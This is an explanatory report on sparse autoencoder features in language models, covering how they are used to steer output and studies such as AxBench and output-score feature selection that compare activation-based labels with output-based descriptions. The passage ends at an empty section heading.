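# Choosing and describing sparse autoencoder features by their effect on a model's output

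## What SAE features are and how they are used to steer a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, called features, chosen from many thousands. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a landmark, a kind of programming error or a verb form. This makes them useful for interpretation, because the features active at a given word roughly describe what the model represents there. It also makes them useful for steering, in which someone raises or lowers a feature while the model runs to change what it writes.

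Steering requires a feature with the right effect, but features come out of training without names. Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it. Because of how an SAE works, the feature's effect on the model's output can differ from what that text suggests. Since early 2025, several groups have proposed describing and choosing features by their effect on output instead.

### The residual stream

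A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token it has processed, the model holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from it and adds that update to it. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A final function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

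Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change to the stream at a middle layer affects the model's output in two ways. The change reaches the unembedding directly, and it also alters the input to later layers, which then compute different outputs.

The individual numbers in the stream are hard to interpret. To explain why, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses: that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors, and that it represents more concepts than the vector has entries by using directions that are nearly at right angles. If both hold, a single entry will take part in many unrelated concepts, so researchers should look for the directions instead.

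### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE tries to recover those directions. It has two halves, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write as

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. The encoder (first line) compares $x$ with a stored pattern for each feature, one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ per feature, and adds an offset. The function $\sigma$ sets weak matches to zero. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, $\sigma$ keeps a value if it reaches a threshold learned for that feature and sets it to zero otherwise. The result $a$ is a very long list of the features' activations, nearly all of which are zero.

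The decoder (second line) builds an approximation of $x$ from that list. Each feature $i$ has its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction $d_i$. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds everything up:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while penalising the SAE for using many features at once. The SAE learns its features without being given a list of concepts. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had about 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, which comes up again in steering.

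A feature has separate encoder and decoder weights. The encoder row determines when it fires, and the decoder direction determines what it adds. Training ties the two together only loosely, because adding $d_i$ has to help rebuild $x$ when feature $i$ fires. The training objective contains no term for the token the model goes on to produce. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. They prefer the decoder direction as the representation of the concept because a good detector may also have to respond to things other than the signal it detects, for instance to cancel out interference, so its weights need not represent that signal alone.

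### Reading a decoder direction with the logit lens

A decoder direction is a list of numbers, no easier to read than the residual stream, but the logit lens translates it into tokens. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), passing the residual stream from a middle layer of GPT-2 straight to the unembedding and skipping the remaining layers. The resulting tokens often made sense as early guesses at the next word. According to nostalgebraist, this works partly because each layer adds a correction to a shared total, which makes the encoding less likely to change between layers.

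The same trick applies to a feature. One takes $d_i$ in place of the stream, applies the model's usual final rescaling (LN, for layer norm), and multiplies by the unembedding:

$$\ell(f_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

The logit lens scores every token in the vocabulary for a given feature, and the highest-scoring tokens are called the feature's logit-lens tokens. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20. For feature 8827 in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, the top five are "hair", "Hair" and "hairs" with a leading space, then "hair" and "Hair" without one. Amplifying this feature will probably make the model write about hair.

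A short list of top tokens does not always reveal a feature's effect. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) examined the full distribution of scores for features in GPT-2 small and found some exceptions. One feature promotes tokens that lack an initial space, which is easy to miss until the whole vocabulary is sorted by that property. Another feature's top tokens suggested that it promotes two-letter capitalised strings, but the full distribution suggested that it promotes tokens in capitals generally.

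The lens also measures only a feature's direct effect on the output. Bloom and Lin warn against reading too much into it for this reason, since a feature may affect the output mostly through later layers. The lens could miss a large part of an early-layer feature's effect, because most of the model's layers come after it. *Query Lens* (2026) extends the method to include some of these indirect effects.

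### Changing a feature while the model runs

To steer with a feature, one runs the model on a prompt up to the SAE's layer and uses the encoder to turn the vector $x$ into activations. One then changes a single activation, $a_i$, to a new value $a_i'$ and runs the decoder. The decoder's output replaces $x$, and the model's remaining layers run on it. The same edit applies at each token as the model generates its answer.

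One detail needs care. The decoder's output is only an approximation of $x$, so substituting it would disturb the model even if nobody had touched the feature. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this by computing the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ beforehand and adding it back afterwards. (The formula in Arad and colleagues has no such step.) With the error restored, everything cancels except the change to the one feature:

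$$x' = x + (a_i' - a_i)\,d_i$$

Steering moves the residual stream along the feature's decoder direction. The encoder row only measures how active the feature was before steering.

There are two common ways to set the new value, $a_i'$. Additive steering adds a constant to the old activation, so the change is the same on every token. Clamping sets $a_i'$ to a fixed target, whatever the old activation was. Suppose the constant and the target are both 10. If the old activation is 0, both methods raise it to 10. If it is 7, addition raises it to 17, while clamping raises it only to 10. If it is 12, addition raises it to 22, while clamping lowers it to 10. Which method works better seems to depend on the setting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found clamping worse than addition on average in Gemma 2 models, though clamping did markedly better in the 9-billion-parameter model than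 in the 2-billion one.

A steering factor sets how strongly a feature is steered, but papers define it differently, so its values are not directly comparable between them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Wu and colleagues multiply the factor by the largest activation recorded for that feature. Arad and colleagues multiply it by the activation of whichever feature is strongest at that point in the prompt, and Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature to absolute values between 100 and 575.

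### How people usually pick a feature

Each layer has tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to read through, so researchers usually label them automatically. A program collects the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and shows them to a language model, which writes a short description of what they have in common, called an activation-based label. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, hosts such labels for many open models and lets users search them. Each feature's page also shows its top passages and the tokens it promotes or suppresses according to the logit lens. This gives users some information about the feature's effect on output, but they normally start their search from the label.

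Suppose someone wants Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open 32-layer model from Meta, to keep mentioning the Eiffel Tower. A search on Neuronpedia finds candidate features in early, middle and late layers. People often choose the middle layers because features there are thought to represent more abstract ideas. Layer 15 has one clear match, feature 21576. The passages that activate it most strongly are unmistakably about the tower, and its highest recorded activation is 4.77.

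The feature does roughly what its label suggests, but only within a narrow range of steering strengths that changes with the prompt. When asked who it is, the model answers as a large metal structure at a steering coefficient of 8 and produces repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it shows no obvious change at 8 and mentions the tower at 11. The user chose the feature based on what activates it, and nothing in the search tested how it would affect the output, so they had to find that out by trying it.

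An early success with steering was *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which Anthropic let the public talk to for 24 hours in May 2024. It mentioned the bridge in most of its replies and, when asked how to spend $10, suggested driving across and paying the toll. But in October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described off-target effects. For example, amplifying a feature for discussions of gender bias also raised the model's score for age bias.

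### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare SAE steering with the alternatives, since anecdotes of this kind are not enough to judge how well it does against them. AxBench covers both detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards one, and the steering half is relevant here.

The benchmark has four lists of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in each of two instruction-trained Gemma 2 models. For each concept, the steered model answers ten everyday instructions from the Alpaca-Eval collection at 14 different steering factors. The instructions do not ask for the concept, so any sign of it should come from the steering. The benchmark uses five of the instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to score the method, to avoid crediting a method for a factor that happened to suit the test instructions.

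A second language model, gpt-4o-mini, acts as judge. It gives each answer three ratings, each 0, 1 or 2: how well the answer incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 gets 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. The ordinary average would be 1.67, so the penalty for one middling rating is mild. A zero is another matter. A model that ignores the steering and answers well earns 0, 2 and 2, which would average 1.33, and AxBench gives it nothing. A model that repeats the name of the concept over and over, without answering the question, also gets nothing. The score rewards only the window in between, which the Eiffel Tower example suggests can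 be small.

SAEs performed poorly at steering. Prompting, in which a language model writes an instruction telling the steered model to include the concept, worked best, followed by finetuning, which retrains the model on examples. SAE steering also lost to difference-in-means, a very simple method that averages the model's internal vectors over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and steers along the resulting direction. It did beat several other supervised methods, including linear probes. But people remembered the paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, which prompted much of the later work on feature selection. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why SAEs also lost to difference-in-means.

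Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the SAEs' results by using labelled examples to pick, for each concept, the feature whose activations best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. These features were much better at detecting the concepts than the original features, but slightly worse at steering the model.

Wu and colleagues took the concept list from Neuronpedia in November 2024, and gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-4o-mini had written most of the labels. They acknowledge that such labels lean towards particular tokens and miss higher-level ideas, and that this at least partly explains the SAEs' poor results. The labels' flaws hurt SAEs more than the other methods. Difference-in-means builds its direction from 144 examples made for the concept, so it doesn't depend on whether the label accurately describes anything inside the model. An SAE feature's direction is already fixed,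 and the judge scores it on whether it produces what its label names. If the label describes what the feature fires on but the feature promotes something else, it will score near zero however strongly and fluently it steers.

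## Experiments on whether a label predicts what a feature does

A low score on AxBench can come from a misleading label or from a useless feature, and telling them apart requires testing the label itself. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested labels for thousands of features in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, comparing activation-based labels with descriptions written from a feature's effect on output. Two earlier studies had already given reasons to doubt the usual labels.

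### Earlier warnings

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A neuron is one of the model's own units, not a direction learned by an SAE, but the same procedure later produced activation-based labels for features. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 explanations that had scored very well on OpenAI's own measure. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test phrases its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the phrases on which the neuron fired.

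Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers as their explanations implied. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. They ran that prompt but replaced the activations of selected neurons with their activations on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their explanations did about as well as neurons selected at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant tokens did much better. So the activations held some information about the neurons' effects that the written explanations did not capture.

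*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to SAEs. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation. It activates where such a word is likely to come next, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. The feature's effect is far easier to describe than its activations, because describing where it activates would require reproducing much of the model's own computation.

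To score descriptions of effects, they had a language model judge how likely a description $z$ was after reading steered text, compared with unsteered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{unsteered text})\big]$$

Features that scored worse on a conventional test of activation-based labels tended to score slightly better on this test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this as a negative correlation between the two kinds of score, which makes a slight correlation sound stronger than it is. The two scores also rated different descriptions of each feature, one written from activating text and one from effects. The result suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects, but it doesn't measure how well an activation-based label predicts those effects.

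### Three ways to describe a feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues start with a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war, because the feature promotes the word "war" in contexts where business writers use it, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the activating text would mention business, so someone who used the feature to steer the model toward business writing would get text about war instead.

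They compared three methods. Each gives evidence about a feature to an explainer, a language model (GPT-4o mini) that writes the description.

MaxAct is the usual activation-based method, in which the explainer labels a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. For SAE features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used existing Neuronpedia labels.

VocabProj gives the explainer a feature's 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring logit-lens tokens. Arad and colleagues build their input and output scores on the same kind of list. VocabProj needs only the model's weights. It projects the decoder direction, though one could project the encoder row instead. In a small trial, the decoder direction gave somewhat better descriptions even of what activates a feature, but the margins of error overlapped. This result is surprising because the encoder determines when a feature fires.

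TokenChange runs the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, then runs it again with the feature clamped to a high value. It averages each vocabulary token's change in logit over all positions and prompts, ranks the tokens by this average, and gives the explainer the 20 at each end. TokenChange is the only one of the three methods that intervenes on the model, so it captures effects that pass through later layers, which the logit lens misses.

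Both output-based methods take little computation. By the paper's estimate, describing one set of features across Gemma 2 2B with MaxAct takes about 140 times as much computation as with VocabProj and nearly 400 times as much as with TokenChange. The saving matters less for models whose features already have public labels.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also combined the methods in two ways. In a raw ensemble, the explainer receives the passages and token lists together and writes one description. A concatenated ensemble joins the finished descriptions end to end.

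### An input test and an output test

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence's score is the feature's highest activation on any token, and the description passes if the first five sentences have a higher average score than the other five. If the feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, the averages are equal and the description fails. A description is therefore unlikely to pass by luck for an SAE feature, which is nearly always at zero, and much more likely to for an ordinary neuron, which rarely is. This makes input scores hard to compare between SAE features and neurons.

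In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at each of four strengths, which gives 12 short texts. Two randomly chosen features each produce a set of 12 in the same way. A judge, again GPT-4o mini, reads the description and picks the set that matches it. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

The test would be unfair if one feature were steered much harder than another. The same clamping value can leave one feature with no visible effect and reduce another to gibberish, and Paulo and colleagues had pointed out that a strong enough push makes any feature easy to describe, because the model then produces the same few tokens whatever the prompt. Their remedy was to match features by how far steering shifts the model's predictions, measured by the KL divergence:

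$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ coming next without steering, and $p'(t)$ is its probability with steering. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose clamping values that brought the divergence to 0.25 and 0.5, using one positive and one negative value for each. When they tried divergences of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features, the results were similar but the text was more broken.

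They call the output test fairly noisy. The negative clamping values probably contribute, since they can push the text away from the concept while the judge checks for more of it. The judge seems adequate. On 100 features, it did as well as each of three graduate students by a standard statistical test that allows it a small margin for being cheaper.

### Results

The study covered 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some of the SAEs take the residual stream as input, and others take the output of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token position at a time. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first and the output test second. The margins of error are roughly one to three percentage points.

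| Description | Gemma 2, residual | Gemma 2, MLP | Llama 3.1, residual | Llama 3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| MaxAct + VocabProj, raw | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
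| All three, raw | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, concatenated | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

On Gemma 2's residual-stream features, activation-based labels predict activations better, while output-based descriptions predict effects better. VocabProj scores about seven points higher than MaxAct on the output test, and the gap looks larger after correcting for guessing. If the judge guesses whenever it can't tell, MaxAct's score of 49.2 means that the judge recognised the steered text for about 24% of features, compared with 35% for VocabProj and 50% for the concatenated ensemble, which did best.

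Gur-Arieh and colleagues say this pattern holds across all models and feature types, but their own results include exceptions. On Llama 3.1's residual-stream features, MaxAct beats VocabProj by more than seven points on the output test and ties with TokenChange. On GPT-2 small's features, the three methods score within 1.3 points of each other. The advantage of output-based descriptions is clear for Gemma 2's residual stream and for the Llama neurons, and doubtful elsewhere.

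The neuron results also indicate whether better activation-based labels would be enough to predict a neuron's effect on the output. The research group Transluce had written several labels for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations. These labels scored 89.8 on the input test, compared with 85.6 for plain MaxAct. On the output test they scored only 39.0, compared with 36.9, a difference within the margin of error.

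MLP features did much worse on the output test. For Gemma 2, the activation-based labels scored 35.1, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and the best ensemble scored 49.9. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLPs change the residual stream gradually, which would make their features harder to steer with. VocabProj's scores improved with depth, as expected of a method that skips everything between the feature and the output.

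Combining all three methods gave the best or nearly the best results on both tests for Gemma 2, but the results depended heavily on how they were combined. On Gemma 2's MLP features, MaxAct alone scored 50.4 on the input test. Appending the other two descriptions lowered the score to 31.6, even though the MaxAct description was unchanged. The tests apparently measure how a description is written as well as whether it is true. The output-based methods and the ensembles were also sensitive to the prompt given to the explainer, so a difference of a few points between two methods may disappear if the prompt is reworded.

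### Comparing the descriptions by hand

Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features to see how the two kinds differ, because the scores only measure how often descriptions fail. Half of the features came from the residual stream and half from MLPs.

In 41% of cases the descriptions were similar. In another 23% the output description was a broader version of the input description. For example, one feature fires on text about bird species and promotes words about birdwatching in general. A further 23% were what they call compositions, in which each description gives part of the answer, as with "war". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, their blog version of the paper, gives another example. An MLP feature in layer 19 fires on "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and its top promoted tokens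 are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". It seems to help the model write phrases like "election year", so steering with it to get more text about politics would probably produce more dates.

The descriptions had no clear relation in the remaining 13%. The comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests. Most features with a plainly wrong label had already dropped out, so the 13% is not an estimate of how often labels mislead.

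The two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, describe a feature with a list of tokens, so they may work poorly for features whose function no token expresses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that track a token's position in the text.

### Reviving "dead" features

MaxAct cannot describe a feature that never fires on the text collected for labelling. Researchers call such features dead, and they make up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs. VocabProj and TokenChange can still describe dead features, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used those descriptions to look for inputs that would activate them. They tried about 1,600 prompts on each of 1,850 dead features. Some prompts were sentences that Gemini wrote from the descriptions, and the rest were random combinations of the feature's promoted and suppressed tokens.

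Of the MLP features, 9.1% activated on at least one prompt, as did 62% of the residual-stream features by the paper's figures. The 62% may be too high, because the paper's count of 491 revived features is 53% of half the sample. One revived feature had a VocabProj description about games and players. It fired on a sentence about player choice and branching storylines, and steering with it made the model write about games.

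That example is unusually clear. Only 12% of the revived features fired on a sentence written by Gemini, while 73% fired on a prompt made of the start-of-text marker and a single token. Firing on such an artificial input doesn't show that a feature does anything in ordinary text, and without a comparison against random tokens it is hard to tell how much the descriptions helped. Whether a feature counts as "dead" also depends on the text used to test it. In one large Gemma 2 9B SAE, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired over 10 million tokens of web text cut into 256-token passages. The figure was 5% with 1,024-token passages and 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data.

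### Later work and Neuronpedia's labels

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) extends VocabProj to describe a feature's input as well as its output. The output method is unchanged. For the input, it compares the encoder row with the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model, to find which tokens should activate the feature. Both descriptions use only the weights, so there is no need to collect text that activates the feature.

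*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) questions whether a feature has a single effect to describe. It argues that neither labels nor readings of the decoder direction show how a change spreads through the rest of the model, and cites earlier findings that the same steering can have different effects on different prompts, occasionally the opposite of the intended one. This is also a problem for TokenChange, which averages over 32 prompts and can hide the variation. The output test uses only three prompts, so a description could pass it and still fail on others.

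Neuronpedia now shows some of its explainers the tokens a feature promotes. Its *np_max-act-logits* method supplies the top ten logit-lens tokens along with the activating text, and *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a version of OpenAI's original procedure, has included top tokens since May 2025. The labels in AxBench predate that change. The *np_max-act* method still uses activating text alone, so readers need to check the method named beside a label to see whether it reflects any output evidence.

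The nearest equivalent in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments is the raw ensemble of MaxAct and VocabProj. On Gemma 2's residual-stream features, the ensemble's input score was ten points higher than MaxAct's, but its output score was less than three points higher and remained below that of VocabProj alone. Neuronpedia uses different prompts, which may work better, but these results suggest that an explainer given both kinds of evidence still mostly describes what activates the feature.

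## Steering experiments that select features by output score

A user can read an output-based description to learn what a feature probably does, but still has to decide whether the feature is worth steering with. Arad and colleagues made that decision using an output score, which measures how much amplifying a feature raises the probability of its own logit-lens tokens. When they discarded features with low scores, SAE steering did two to three times as well on AxBench as Wu and colleagues had reported. The score helps, but much of that improvement has other causes.

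### The input score and the output score

Both scores start from $\ell$, the list of a feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens. The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature. For each feature, Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 passages from Neuronpedia and noted the token in each passage on which the feature fired most strongly. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the input score is the share of them that also appear in $\ell$:

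$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires running the model. The prompt is "In my experience,", chosen because it suggests no particular subject. The model runs on it once normally and once with feature $i$ amplified:

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s \cdot a_{\max}$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the strongest feature's activation at that point, and the steering factor $s$ is 10. Among the 20 tokens in $\ell$, let $\ell^*$ be the one that ranks highest in the model's predictions for the next token. Its rank-weighted probability is

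$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*)$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the change in this quantity:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The rank weight makes almost no difference. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most $1/p$ tokens can have a probability of $p$ or higher. A token with probability $p$ therefore ranks no lower than $1/p$. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If $\ell^*$ has a probability of 0.01, it ranks 100th or better, and its weight is at least 1 − 100/256,000, or 0.9996.

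The unsteered term is also usually tiny, because few features promote tokens that are likely after a neutral prompt. For most features, the output score is therefore very nearly the probability of a single token under strong steering. Arad and colleagues say one can skip the unsteered term and run the model only once, though this would overrate a feature that promotes "the" or "I", which are already likely after that prompt.

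The output score favours features that promote a single token. A feature that raises one token's probability to 40% scores about 0.4, while a feature that raises 20 tokens to 4% each scores about 0.04, even though those 20 tokens together take up 80% of the probability. Features for a broad topic or a style of writing could easily look useless by this measure.

The steering factor of 10 is also higher than one would normally use to generate text. In the paper's examples of successful steering, the best factors include 1.6, 4 and 6. A high output score shows that strong steering promotes the expected tokens. The later experiments test whether some smaller factor produces readable text about the same thing.

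### The "primary" and "hair" features

Arad and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features. One is feature 9508 in layer 8, which fires on the word "primary" and whose top logit-lens tokens are spellings of "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. They call this an input feature. When they steered with it on the prompt "She saw a", a low steering factor had no effect, and a high one made the model repeat "school" and occasionally "primary school".

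At high strength, the feature clearly affects the output by promoting words that tend to follow "primary", so the model continues as if that had been the previous word. At a medium factor, the model wrote about a teacher, which the paper counts as no steering effect but which may be a weak version of the same effect. The output score misses this because it covers only the feature's own logit-lens tokens. TokenChange covers the whole vocabulary, so it would be more likely to detect the effect.

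The hair feature, number 8827 in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, which makes it an output feature. The input score of 0 means none of the tokens that activate it most strongly are in its logit-lens list. It presumably fires on words that come shortly before "hair", though the paper doesn't show them. At the feature's best steering factor, the model continued the same prompt with text about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher factor, the model wrote "hair" over and over.

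### Where each kind of feature occurs

Arad and colleagues measured how common these cases are by scoring 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, for a total of 2,600 features in the 2-billion-parameter model and 4,200 in the 9-billion-parameter one. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have low input scores and high output scores. Features in between mostly scored low on both.

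People often look for steering features in the middle layers. By these two scores, a typical feature there neither detects nor promotes its logit-lens tokens. It may still do something useful that those tokens don't reflect.

One objection is that the logit lens often gives nonsense in early layers. Arad and colleagues reply that many features there have coherent tokens, as high input scores in layers 0 and 1 show. One layer-1 feature, for instance, fires on "cleared" and "clearing" and has "cleared", "clearance" and "cleaned" among its top tokens. That answers the objection for the input score, but Gemma 2 may be an unusually favourable case because it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end. An early feature that detects a word can therefore have a decoder direction close to that word's vector, in which case the logit lens returns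 the word. A model with separate matrices might have lower input scores in its early layers.

### Features that score high on both

Few features had high scores of both kinds. Arad and colleagues looked at some of these hybrid features in the 2-billion-parameter model and found that they often steer the model towards a neighbouring word instead of the expected one:

| Layer and feature | Input score | Output score | Top logit-lens tokens | Word the steered model used |
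|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6824 | 0.911 | 0.126 | "have", "has" | "been" |
| 17, 15607 | 0.867 | 0.354 | "long" | "term" |
| 18, 6820 | 0.867 | 0.215 | "contact" | "lenses" |
| 20, 448 | 0.867 | 0.299 | "missions" | "statement" |

As with "primary", the model probably produces "lenses" because it behaves as if "contact" had just appeared in the text. Here, though, "lenses" is also in the feature's logit-lens list, lower down. Because the output score uses the best result among the 20 tokens, a feature can score well through "lenses" while doing little for "contact". Someone who wanted text about contacting people would get text about eyewear, and couldn't predict this from the output score alone.

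Arad and colleagues checked this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether two words appear together more often than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

A positive pointwise mutual information (PMI) means that two words occur together more often than chance would predict. The paper measured PMI between each feature's top logit-lens token and the tokens the steered model produced. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had clearly higher PMI than the others, whatever their output score. Features with a high output score and a low input score had negative PMI on average, because steering with them tends to produce the top token itself, and a word rarely follows itself in ordinary text. The check used only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, since the reference corpus had no figures for the rest. The result suggests that a high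 input score is a mild warning sign even when the output score is good.

### Filtering out features with low output scores

In their main test, Arad and colleagues checked whether output scores predict success at steering. They steered with each sampled feature on 50 neutral openings, such as "The legend goes that", and generated up to 20 tokens after each. They measured generation success as the average number of logit-lens tokens per text.

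Steering a feature can produce a high count by making the model repeat one word, so the researchers discarded any steering factor that gave an average count above 3. From the rest, they chose the factor with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another model, and it rises when the text is incoherent.

Without filtering, generation success averaged 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Even a threshold of 0.01, which removed about 60% of the features, raised it by around 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

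Filtering by output score helps even within late layers, where high scores are concentrated. Arad and colleagues tested whether avoiding early layers would give the same benefit without the score by repeating the experiment on layers 16–25 of the smaller model and 24–41 of the larger one. Unfiltered features from those layers averaged about 0.8, and filtering them by score raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. The choice of layer therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the original gain.

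However, the test is partly circular. Generation success counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score, and "In my experience," is also one of the 50 openings. The result shows that features which promote their tokens under a single strong intervention also promote them in longer texts at lower steering strengths. This was not guaranteed, but the result doesn't show that the texts are about anything a user asked for.

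The paper's side-by-side examples also exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Three features with output scores of 0, for engineers, machines and exposure, appear to have no effect, but the text shown for each was generated with a steering factor of 0.2, the weakest tried. The successful examples beside them use factors up to 30 times as high.

### Results on AxBench

AxBench is a more independent test because a language model judges the steered text against a feature's label, without seeing the feature's logit-lens tokens. Arad and colleagues used the instruction-trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the benchmark's 500 concepts for each of layers 20 and 31. They compared their results with Wu and colleagues' published scores for other methods.

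Three of those methods have not appeared earlier in this report. LoRA is a low-compute form of finetuning that trains small additions to the model's weights. LoReFT trains a small edit to the model's internal vectors instead. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues proposed, learns a single direction for each concept from labelled examples and uses it for both detection and steering.

| Method | Source of the score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
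|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Wu and colleagues | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as first published | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score ≥ 0.0001 | Arad and colleagues | 0.325 | 0.401 |
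| SAE, output score ≥ 0.001 | Arad and colleagues | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score ≥ 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score ≥ 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain by comparing the bottom row with the score that Wu and colleagues published for SAEs. But they also reran the benchmark with no filter, and that alone raised the scores. At layer 20, the rerun accounts for 0.10 of the total gain of 0.36, and filtering for 0.25. At layer 31, the rerun accounts for 0.25 of the 0.33, and filtering for 0.08. Filtering multiplied the score from the unfiltered rerun by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

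### Why the unfiltered rerun scored higher

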